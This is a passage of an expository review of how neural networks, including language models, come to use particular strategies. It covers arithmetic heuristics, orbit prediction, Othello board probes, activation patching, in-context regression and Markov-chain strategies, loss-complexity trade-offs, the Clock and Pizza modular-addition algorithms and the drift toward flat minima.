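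*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) tests a heuristic that predicts the carry using only the digits one column ahead. If the tens digits add up to 10 or more, the heuristic carries 1, and if they add up to 8 or less, it carries nothing. If they add up to 9, the carry depends on the ones digits, which the heuristic doesn't use, so its prediction is a guess.

Two digits can add up to any of 19 totals, from 0 to 18. The heuristic always gets the first digit right for 18 of these totals and gets it right half the time for the other, so the paper predicts an accuracy of 18.5/19, or 97.4%. The openly released models Gemma and Mistral scored 97.1% and 94.6% without a worked example in the prompt, and 98.0% and 97.5% with one.

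This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The prediction gives equal weight to all 19 possible totals of two digits. If the digits are uniformly random, however, one pair in ten adds up to 9, the most common total, and the heuristic should score only 95%. A model that made random errors on 3% of all sums would also score 97%. The location of the errors is better evidence. The paper reports that models that read numbers digit by digit do poorly exactly where the heuristic is insufficient.

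Even so, a different method could make the same errors. A mismatch is stronger evidence, because a model that is reliably right when the tens digits add up to 9 can't be relying on this heuristic alone. No choice of inputs can distinguish strategies that always give the same answer, as bubble sort and merge sort do.

### Fine-tuning on a small new task

After researchers fine-tune a model on a few examples, the way it generalizes to new cases shows which cases it treats as alike. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* to test whether a model that predicts orbits has learned the law of gravity.

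They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as sequences of planet positions. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, explaining more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The team supplied the true force for 1% of the points in the orbits of our own solar system, and the model's predictions for the remaining points were poor. A simple method that started from the true positions, velocities and masses did well with the same kind of sample, so the task was feasible.

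In a larger experiment, the team fine-tuned the model on the size of the force in thousands of systems, then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The same search on predictions based on the true state gave Newton's law every time.

A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so a model can't work out the size of the force from positions alone. To allow for this, the team included two labelled points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but it too failed to recover Newton's law.

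A model that fails a test for Newton's law may still have a coherent method. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits by treating them as ellipses, without any concept of gravitational force. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained smaller transformers on simplified orbits to see which approach the models would learn. They first identified a problem with the original set-up, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. Neighbouring bins started out as unrelated tokens, and the trained model had learned only roughly which ones were close together, so it could not calculate distances reliably.

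The new models used continuous coordinates, with some noise added during training. When a model received 100 earlier positions as input, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but the force less well (about 0.9). When it received only two, the probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The models with the longer context predicted orbits more accurately, even though their representation was less Newtonian. Fitting ellipses is therefore a third candidate for the original model's strategy, alongside Newton's law and a jumble of heuristics, though these results don't show that the original model used it.

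Fine-tuning also changes the model, so the test is most useful for predicting how the model will behave on other new tasks and less conclusive about how it made its original predictions. If the model fails to produce forces after fine-tuning on a few examples, the original model may not have computed them, or it may have computed them in a form that fine-tuning did not use.

### Reading a board from activations

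Probes avoid this problem because they leave the model unchanged. The best-known example uses Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Each game was a list of squares, with no information about the board or the rules. The model's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because another model trained without any games that opened on C5 (one of the four possible first moves) still had an error rate of 0.02%.

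The team then trained probes to determine from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% error on a network with random weights. Two-layer probes were wrong on 1.7% of squares for the trained network and 25.4% for the random one. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board non-linearly.

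Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that earlier linear probes had failed because they classified Othello discs as black or white, whereas the model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes that used the model's classification were more than 99% accurate from the fourth layer onwards. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers described the information differently from the way the model encodes it.

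A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model does, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one disc, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Measured against that board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the change and 0.12 with it. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach. The model therefore uses its representation of the board to predict moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven other language models trained on Othello also represent the board, and in similar ways.

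### From a board to many local rules

We can know that the model represents the board without knowing how it works out the board from the moves. A person would update the board after every move, but a transformer with eight layers can't make 50 updates in sequence in a single pass. Later work suggests that this model combines many small rules instead. For example, one neuron activates when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

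In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such rules by fitting a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron's activity. In the sixth of the model's eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

They then switched off the neurons that detect one pattern that makes a square legal, such as a diagonal line of discs. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the square's probability by at least 90% in 34% of the positions with that pattern, but in only 8% of positions where a different pattern made the square legal. The rules therefore affect the predictions. In most positions, however, the model still gave the square a substantial probability with those neurons off, so it must also use other mechanisms.

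The model uses local rules to build a representation of the board and then to read legal moves from it, so the board and the rules belong to the same explanation. Whether that counts as "understanding Othello" depends on the level of detail. Unlike a complete algorithm, a collection of rules can fail in unusual positions. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that by the 58th move the model assigns about 7% of its probability to illegal moves. Its loss at that point must therefore be at least 0.07 nats above the lowest possible loss, even though its top choice is nearly always legal.

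Fine-tuning gives less favourable results. Vafa and colleagues trained their own Othello models, then fine-tuned them on 100 small datasets that assigned each board a random label of 0 or 1. A model that represents games as boards should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and should usually distinguish between different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, their transformer scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict Othello moves had not improved either score.

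One reason may be that predicting legal moves doesn't require knowing the whole board. A model fine-tuned to reconstruct boards often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Confusing two boards that allow the same moves doesn't increase the loss on the next move, so training does little to make the model distinguish them.

A model can also play unreliably even when probes recover its board well. Li and colleagues trained another model on about 110,000 championship games, and probes recovered its board with an error of 9.4%. Cao and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which a model trained on championship games accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small share of the model's moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid.

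### Changing activations to find how models add

Interventions can also show which parts of a model produce an answer, even if researchers have no idea in advance what those parts do. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used them to study how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Their main example was Llama3-8B, which reads every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token and therefore never sees separate digits. They used a method called activation patching:

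1. Run the model on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and record its activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt, but replace the activation of one component with the recorded one.
3. Measure how much the probability shifts from the original answer, 158, to the other answer, 38.

A large shift means the component matters. The components that mattered formed a circuit, the part of a network that carries out a particular task. When the team replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, the circuit retained 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough.

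Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers, or to a first number within a certain range. No single pattern identifies the answer, 158, but many of the neurons raise its score slightly, and it ends up with the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this method a bag of heuristics. They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of pattern.

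To check that these patterns produce the answers, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy on prompts that fitted the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it generally fell less on other prompts. It did not fall further partly because the remaining heuristics still favoured the right answer. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 25 most relevant neurons per layer for each prompt reduced accuracy almost to zero.

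This is strong evidence that the neurons matter, but weaker evidence that "a bag of heuristics" is the best description of what they do. The researchers chose the pattern types by eye and counted a neuron as a match if its activity overlapped with a pattern by more than 60%. They also warn that models may work differently if they process numbers one digit at a time.

Other researchers describe a more orderly mechanism for the same ability. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that models represent each number by its position in cycles of various lengths. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds such a mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B when the model answers questions about hours, days and months. To find the month six months after August, the model computes 8 + 6 = 14 using ordinary base-10 addition, then converts 14 to February. The paper traces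 the addition to 28 neurons and reports that the model reuses them across several subjects.

The two descriptions overlap. A neuron that responds to every tenth number fits both a rule about last digits and a wave with a period of ten. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves but consider them only part of a broader mechanism. A reused mechanism of 28 neurons seems more like a general method than a set of unrelated rules, although the finding covers only one model and a narrow range of tasks.

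### Why several explanations can fit one network

More experiments might settle the disagreement about waves and rules, but in some networks even a complete search finds several explanations that fit. In their tiny XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 working circuits with an average of 536 valid interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total. They also found 159 perfect matches for the two candidate algorithms, including some for each.

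As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less of the network unused. The team also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

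Two different explanations of a model's strategy may both predict what it will do and let engineers change its behaviour. Having two may not matter if the model will be used only in conditions like those of the tests. It matters more if the model will face unfamiliar inputs, where explanations that have agreed so far could make different predictions.

Researchers could also set stricter requirements for accepting an explanation. Choosing the simplest one did not solve the problem in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a different algorithm. They would rather require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. They acknowledge that large language models may not have this problem, but argue that anyone who believes so should explain why.

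Some explanations conflict only because they describe the model at different levels of precision. *Dmitry's Koan* argues that we can interpret a network only at a given precision, and suggests checking an explanation on weaker versions of the model, such as earlier checkpoints with a known loss. By this standard, a circuit that retains 96% of a model's performance on arithmetic explains the model at that precision. The remaining 4% could be noise, or it could come partly from another method that matters only for unusual sums.

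### A worked decision on addition

Suppose we want to know how a base model adds three-digit numbers. It reads and writes one digit at a time, and we have three candidate strategies:

- Recall: the model has memorised the answers to sums that were common in its training text.
- One-column lookahead: it adds each column correctly but predicts the carry from the next column alone, and guesses if that column adds up to 9.
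- Full carrying: it takes every column into account.

Common sums such as 200 + 300 can't separate these strategies, because all three get them right. Rare sums can rule out pure recall. To separate the other two, we need rare sums whose tens digits add up to 9, in pairs that differ only in the last digit:

327 + 271 = 598

327 + 278 = 605

The lookahead strategy cannot determine whether the first digit should be 5 or 6. For each group of sums, we record the average probability the model gives to the whole correct answer. We leave out sums whose ones digits add to 9, and make half of the sums in the last group carry from the ones column. We can also replace the activations at the last digit of 327 + 271 with those from 327 + 278.

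| Test | Recall | One-column lookahead | Full carrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sums, tens not adding up to 9 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Rare sums, tens not adding up to 9 | Near 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Rare sums, tens adding up to 9 | Near 0 | About 0.5 | Near 1 |
| Patching the last digit | No clear prediction | First digit stays undecided | First digit changes from 5 to 6 |

We should report the two halves of the last group separately. A model that always guesses "no carry" also averages 0.5, but it gets every sum like 327 + 271 right and every sum like 327 + 278 wrong.

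If the model scores near 1 on all the sums, we can reject recall and one-column lookahead, but not a heuristic that looks two columns ahead. That heuristic never fails on three-digit sums, so we would need longer ones, such as 3,327 + 2,671 = 5,998 and 3,327 + 2,678 = 6,005. Each extra column that adds up to 9 lets us rule out a lookahead one column longer. Even if the model passed all of these tests, we would have to look inside it to find out whether it carries column by column, uses waves or combines a large number of accurate rules.

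As a separate check, we could fine-tune the model to answer whether a sum carries into the hundreds, using only examples in which the tens digits do not add up to 9. Full carrying and one-column lookahead fit these examples equally well, so the model's answers on sums where the tens digits do add up to 9 would show which rule it tends to extend.

The test will most likely show a mixture of strategies. Suppose the model gives the right answer an average probability of 0.95 on rare sums without a 9 and 0.8 on those with one. It can't be using recall alone, and random slips alone would not be concentrated in the second group. If we ignore the slips, a model that used full carrying 60% of the time and lookahead 40% of the time would average 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 on sums with a 9.

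The individual probabilities show how the model mixes the two methods. If it uses full carrying for some sums and lookahead for others, the probabilities will cluster near 1 and 0.5. If it combines both methods every time, most will be near 0.8. In that case, the right answer will always be the most probable one, so checking only the model's top choice won't reveal the mixture. We could then switch off the components that pass on information about the last digit. If the model also uses lookahead, the average probability for sums with a 9 should fall to about 0.5 instead of zero, while the first digit of the other sums should hardly change.

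## Small tasks in which the rival strategies are known

A test like the one for addition can only rule out strategies that somebody has thought of. For most of what a language model does, nobody knows all the candidate strategies or the entropy floor. Researchers avoid both problems by training small transformers on artificial data. Because they choose the random process that generates the data, they can write down the best possible predictor and its main rivals, compute the loss of each, and measure how close a trained model's outputs come to them. In several of these tasks, the model ends up with a strategy other than the lowest-loss one, or settles on the lowest-loss one only after using another for much of its training.

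### Memorising and generalising in linear regression

In-context linear regression is one of the most studied of these tasks. The prompt contains example pairs of an input x and a target y, and the model has to predict the target for a new input. Each x is a list of numbers, and each y is the weighted sum w · x plus random noise. The model isn't given the coefficients w and has to work them out from the examples.

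In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied how many rules a model saw in training. They drew a fixed set of rules, each with eight coefficients, from a normal distribution. For every training sequence, they picked one of these rules at random and generated 16 new examples of it. The loss was the mean squared error, which measures prediction error for numbers as cross-entropy does for tokens.

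Two predictors matter here. The memorising predictor stores all the training rules. It weights each one by how well it fits the examples so far and takes the average:

ŵ = Σ wᵢ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²)

where Eᵢ is the sum of the squared errors of rule i on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The generalising predictor stores no rules. It uses ridge regression, which fits new coefficients to the examples and pulls them slightly towards zero:

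ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X holds the inputs, y the targets, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose each rule has a single coefficient, w, and training used only w = 1 and w = −1. The noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt has four examples, all with x = 1. If the targets average 1, the memorising predictor estimates w as 1.00 and ridge regression estimates it as 0.94. If they average 0.5 because the prompt uses a new rule, ridge regression gives 0.47, but the memorising predictor still gives 1.00, the closest value used in training.

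For any finite set of training rules, the memorising predictor has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution. Ridge regression always has a slightly higher loss there, though the difference shrinks as the number of rules grows. A model that uses ridge regression therefore has a loss above the minimum, and this gap allows its strategy to differ from memorising.

When trained on up to about 64 rules, the eight-layer transformer performed like the memorising predictor. With more rules it moved towards ridge regression and did much better than the memorising predictor on new rules, though its training loss was higher. Raventós and colleagues then gave the models more examples of the same rules. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, the extra examples encouraged memorisation. Above the threshold, they made the model's predictions more like ridge regression, even though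 memorising would have reduced the loss further. At 32,768 rules, the standard training run already included about 3,900 sequences for each rule.

One possible explanation is that the transformer memorised the rules but could store them only roughly. To test this, the team blurred each rule in the memorising predictor, using the amount of blur that worked best on new rules, but the transformer still outperformed it.

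The threshold depends on the model and the task. For a four-layer transformer, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 rules. Making the model wider or deeper raised the threshold, and stronger weight decay lowered it. The threshold also roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from 8 to 16 and then to 32, even though the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of coefficients.

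### Four algorithms for Markov chains

Linear regression has two obvious candidate strategies. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied a task with four. The task is also closer to language modelling, because the model predicts the next state in a sequence generated by a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. They created between 4 and 2,048 chains with ten states each, and trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 512 states, with each sequence generated by one randomly chosen chain.

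| Algorithm | What it counts in the context | What it predicts from |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram retrieval | How often each state occurs | Training chains with similar state frequencies |
| Bigram retrieval | How often each state follows each other state | Training chains with similar transitions |
| Unigram inference | How often each state occurs | The counts themselves |
| Bigram inference | How often each state follows each other state | The counts themselves |

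Bigram inference adds one to each count so that no transition has zero probability. If state A is followed by another state 20 times in the context, and 8 of those times by B, the predicted probability of B after A is (8 + 1)/(20 + 10), or 0.30. Bigram retrieval predicts best on the training chains, and bigram inference on new ones.

Two tests distinguish the algorithms. Shuffling the context destroys transition information but keeps the state frequencies, so it should worsen predictions only if the model uses bigrams. To detect retrieval, the team gave the model sequences from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of unseen random chains.

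Park and colleagues also fitted the model's output at each checkpoint as a weighted average of the four algorithms' outputs, and the fit was almost perfect. With 64 training chains, the largest weight shifted from unigram inference to bigram inference, and then, after about 1,000 steps, slowly to bigram retrieval. The order depended on the set-up. With 128 chains and a different way of encoding position, unigram retrieval lasted much longer and both bigram algorithms appeared late.

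During these changes, the loss on the training chains moved smoothly, with no sign that one algorithm was replacing another. The error on new chains fell when bigram inference took over and rose again when bigram retrieval replaced it. The team could predict this fall and rise from weights fitted only to sequences from the training chains. Some evidence also comes from the network's neurons, from which the team could reconstruct the training chains' transition probabilities during the retrieval phases but not while bigram inference was dominant.

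Small design choices also changed which strategies appeared. Making the model four times as wide raised the number of chains needed for bigram inference by a factor of 16, to 1,024. With only two states per chain, which makes each chain easier to memorise, bigram inference almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. When each token encoded a whole transition, unigram retrieval disappeared, presumably because the model no longer needed an extra attention mechanism to count transitions.

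### Weighing loss against complexity

Fitting new weights at every checkpoint shows how the mixture changes but not why. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formula that predicts the mixture from the length of training and the number of training tasks. It treats the memorising and generalising predictors as two hypotheses about the data, and training as gradually accumulating evidence for one or the other.

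The derivation has four steps.

1. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of memorising are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the two predictors give to the training data.

2. The logarithm of the probability a predictor gives to the data is minus its average loss times the number of sequences. Each sequence therefore adds L_gen − L_mem, the difference between the two predictors' losses, to the log odds.

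3. A neural network learns less from each step than an ideal Bayesian learner would. Its excess loss typically falls in proportion to 1/N^α, where N is the number of training steps, and adding this up over all the steps gives a total proportional to N^(1−α). Wurgaft and colleagues therefore count N steps as only γN^(1−α) sequences' worth of evidence.

4. The prior favours simple predictors. A predictor of complexity K has a prior probability proportional to 2 to the power −K^β.

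Together these give the log odds in favour of memorising:

η = γ N^(1−α) (L_gen − L_mem) − (K_mem^β − K_gen^β) log 2

The weight on the memorising predictor is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), and the generalising predictor gets the rest. The model's predicted output is the weighted average of the two predictors' outputs.

In theory, K is the length of the shortest program that implements the predictor, but no method can compute that in general. The team estimated it by compressing each predictor's source code and the data it needs with four standard compression programs and taking the smallest result. The memorising predictor needs a table of all the training tasks, so its K grows with the number of tasks, while the generalising predictor's K stays the same.

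Suppose, using invented numbers, that α is 0.5, γ is 10, the difference in loss is 0.01 nats and the whole complexity term is 20. The two sides balance when 10 × √N × 0.01 = 20, which is at 40,000 steps. The weight on memorising is 0.06 at 30,000 steps and 0.91 at 50,000. If doubling the number of tasks halves the difference in loss and doubles the complexity term, the balance point moves to 640,000 steps, 16 times as many.

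The formula therefore makes several predictions:

- Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the model generalises. Later, the difference in loss adds up and the model starts to memorise.
- The change is gradual at first, then rapid near the balance point.
- The time before memorising takes over grows faster than in proportion to the number of tasks. If there are so many tasks that the two predictors have almost the same loss, the change may never happen in practice.

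Wurgaft and colleagues tested these predictions on three tasks. The first was linear regression. In the second, the model saw balls drawn from one of a set of urns, each with its own mixture of ball types, and had to predict the next ball. In the third, the model had to label an item either from labelled examples in the prompt or from memory. The researchers tried 72 combinations of task, context length, task dimension and model width, with 11 training runs for each. For each combination, they fitted only α, β and γ, using 80% of the settings for training time and number of tasks and holding back the other 20%.

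The formula fitted the models' predictions very well. It explained 97% of the variance in regression on average, matched the model on 92% of classifications, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the model's output on the urns. Part of this fit is easy to achieve, because the two predictors give similar outputs when there are many tasks, so almost any mixture of them fits. In a harder test, the team directly measured how close each model was to the two predictors, and the formula's predicted weights correlated with this measure at 0.98 or 0.99 in all three tasks. Removing any of the three parameters made the fit worse. Without β, for instance, the penalty for complexity was far too strong.

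The prediction about time also roughly held. On the urns, the training time at which models switched to memorising grew faster than the number of urns. Looking for the switch took 2 million training steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512, compared with 100,000 for smaller numbers. The last two switches came later than the formula predicted. These runs also used a gradually decreasing step size, because models trained with a constant one often stopped partway towards memorising. Decreasing the step size did not always solve this problem. In one regression experiment, it worked when the step size rose over the first 500 steps but failed when it rose over the first 5,000.

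The formula also doesn't cover the start of training, before either predictor describes the model. In three of the classification set-ups, the compression measure underestimated the complexity of copying a label from the prompt, and the team got a good fit only after multiplying the code size of the generalising predictor by five. The derivation is loose in one place, because γ by definition depends on a predictor's loss, but the fit uses a single value for both predictors. The formula describes only outputs, so a close fit doesn't show that the network contains two separate mechanisms and averages their results.

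The fitted value of β fell as the models got wider, so wider models had a smaller complexity penalty and memorised more. This matches the higher thresholds for larger networks in the regression and Markov-chain experiments. But Park and colleagues note that earlier work by Kirsch and colleagues found the opposite effect of width, so the direction may depend on the task.

### Strategies that appear and fade

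A generalising strategy is called transient if the model later stops using it. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied such strategies in two-layer transformers trained on linear regression, in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. With 16 to 128 training rules, the error on new rules first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the model specialised in the rules it had seen. With 362 rules or more, the models approached ridge regression and stayed there.

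They explain this by the same trade-off, but measure complexity in the trained network instead of in a computer program. Their measure, the local learning coefficient, estimates how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly at random. If many such changes barely raise the loss, the solution uses fewer effective parameters and counts as simpler. Models that memorised became more complex as the number of rules grew, and passed ridge regression at around the number of rules where transience began. This supports the explanation, though the memorising models' complexity unexpectedly stopped rising above 32 rules, perhaps because these models only approximated the memorising predictor.

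A more serious problem with the explanation is that none of Carroll and colleagues' models above the threshold ended up memorising. The theory they draw on implies that every model should, because the evidence from the loss eventually outweighs any fixed difference in complexity. They suggest that the models may have lacked capacity or training time, or lost their ability to change, or that gradient descent may differ from Bayesian inference here, but they reach no conclusion.

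Wurgaft and colleagues think that the models above the threshold are still moving towards memorisation, only very slowly. Raventós and colleagues had concluded the opposite because their models kept getting closer to ridge regression. But a model can get closer to both predictors at once. Suppose the two predictors are 10 units apart, and a model starts 6 units from ridge regression and 9 from memorisation. If it ends up 5 units from ridge regression and 7 from memorisation, it has moved 1 unit closer to the first and 2 units closer to the second. Wurgaft and colleagues found this pattern in regression with 256 and 512 rules. It is not known whether such a model would ever fully switch to memorisation. When Raventós and colleagues trained their small models four times as long, the threshold stayed where it was.

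The trade-off between loss and complexity also doesn't explain how one strategy turns into another inside the network. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. A two-layer transformer received two labeled handwritten characters, then a third of the same kind as one of them, and had to predict the third character's label. Each of the 12,800 kinds of character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either copy the label from the prompt or memorize it.

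Swapping the two labels in the prompt showed whether the model was copying or relying on memory. A model that copies gives the swapped label, while one that relies on memory gives the original. Copying became dominant early in training, then slowly gave way to memory. In its final strategy, the model used its memory to pick the correct label from those in the prompt, whichever character that label was attached to. It performed barely above chance when the correct label was missing from the prompt.

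Both strategies use the second layer to find a label and copy it. Replacing that layer in models from different points in training with the one from the end of training hardly changed the models' behaviour. The switch between strategies happens in the first layer. In the earlier copying strategy, this layer attaches each character to the label that follows it, while in the later strategy the label's position attends mainly to itself.

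This sharing helps explain why a temporary strategy appears. When Singh and colleagues randomised the labels in every prompt, so that only copying could work, a new network learned very slowly. It learned quickly if they gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up with the memory-based strategy. The memory-based strategy therefore helps copying develop before replacing it. But if the memory-based strategy had already fully formed, copying never appeared. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

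They also built a simple mathematical model in which the two strategies share some components and compete for others. The copying strategy is quicker to learn but has a slightly higher final loss, so it appears first and then fades. In the model, copying would last if its final loss were as low as its rival's. In the original task, the character in the prompt and the one to be labelled were different drawings, which made matching harder. When the team used the same drawing for both, copying appeared and persisted. The change had the same effect in 12-layer transformers, although copying faded so slowly in the comparison run that it had not disappeared by the end.

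Shared components can't fully explain transience, because Wurgaft and colleagues found it in a one-layer transformer trained on the urns, which has no two-layer copying circuit to share. The two accounts are compatible if the trade-off determines which strategy the model eventually uses and the shared components affect how quickly each strategy forms.

### Two ways to add on a circle

The rival strategies described so far give different answers, at least on new tasks. But in modular addition, networks can get every answer right and still work differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping around at 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. They identified two algorithms, both of which start by placing the numbers around a circle.

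The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, as we do when we work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. The network must multiply the coordinates of the two points to do this. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between them instead. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only needs to find which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, without multiplying the inputs.

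The midpoint method has a weakness. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is at the centre, where all the lines meet. The same is true of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The scores that the two algorithms give to a possible answer c show this:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave an accuracy of 33%, and three gave 91%. The full network was always right.

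Researchers can tell the two algorithms apart because the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the two inputs in a Pizza network but mostly doesn't in a Clock network. A second test measures how similarly small changes to the first and second input affect the scores. On a scale where 1 means exactly the same, the result was 0.99 for a typical Pizza network and 0.33 for a typical Clock network.

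Which algorithm a network learned depended mainly on the strength of its attention mechanism, which can multiply inputs. Zhong and colleagues varied this strength from fixed, uniform attention to ordinary learned attention. Networks mostly learned Pizza when attention was weak and Clock when it was strong. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn Clock, probably because the extra width mainly benefits the layers that compute absolute values. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms.

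Even for a task this simple, these two algorithms don't account for most of the networks. Among the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy on held-out sums, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles. For networks with two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left open how these networks add.

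*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* finds that Clock and Pizza share an abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. In both kinds of network, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, such as every fourth one, and the groups together single out one answer. Clock and Pizza still differ in how they combine the two inputs, which is why only Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

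### How far the results carry over

The specific numbers do not carry over to language models, or even from one small model to another. In linear regression with eight coefficients, models stopped memorising at a few hundred rules in one study and at more than 16,000 in another. The studies used different networks, noise levels and definitions of the threshold.

The loss-complexity formula is also hard to apply to natural text because it requires a list of candidate strategies, the loss of each and the size of a program that implements it. In the artificial tasks, researchers know these because they generated the data. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear even how to divide a large collection of text into tasks and count them. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that their approach might explain why some language models learn a grammar while others learn a set of heuristics, but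 their experiments do not test this.

The direction of the trade-off is more likely to carry over than its exact form, since the same direction appeared in several tasks and with two different measures of complexity. But the direction alone isn't enough to predict which strategy a large language model will learn. Larger networks seem able to memorise more, which favours memorising, while text contains far more kinds of task than these experiments did, which favours generalising. Developers might also stop pretraining before a slow change of strategy is complete, and the model's strategy would then depend partly on when they stopped.

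## Why training favours some strategies over others

Using the loss-complexity formula requires a list of rival strategies. Nobody has such a list for a model trained on the web, so more general explanations start from the training process. One is that gradient descent drifts towards weights around which the loss is flat. A second is that it tends to find simple solutions, where simplicity can be defined mathematically. The third is that what a model learns early affects what it can learn later.

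### The drift towards flat minima

The usual measure of flatness is the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss (its second derivative) along every weight. The smaller the trace, the flatter the minimum.

If many settings of the weights give perfect predictions, they can form a connected surface, like the floor of a valley. Liu and colleagues proved that gradient descent on small batches keeps moving after it reaches this floor, because the gradient is noisy, and that it moves towards places where the valley walls are less steep.

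1. The noise never dies out. Suppose "yes" follows a context with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3, and the model predicts exactly that. Each "yes" in the training text still pushes the score of "yes" up by 0.3 units, and each "no" pushes it down by 0.7. The pushes cancel on average, but every single step moves the weights.

2. The noise matches the curvature. In this example the variance of the push is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and the curvature of the loss is 0.7 × 0.3, also 0.21. This equality, the Bartlett identity, holds in every direction at a perfect minimum. Along the valley floor the curvature is zero, so there is no noise in that direction.

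3. Noise across the valley causes a push along it. Let s be the position along the floor, u the distance from it, and h(s) the curvature of the walls. The loss above the floor is ½h(s)u², so its slope along the valley is ½h′(s)u². Since u² is never negative, this slope always pushes towards smaller h, whichever side of the floor the weights are on. With a step size of η and one example per batch, the noise keeps u² at about η/2, which gives a drift of η²h′(s)/4 per step.

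With many weights, the trace replaces h. The drift is slow, and halving the step size divides it by four. Larger batches also weaken it, because averaging over more examples reduces the noise.

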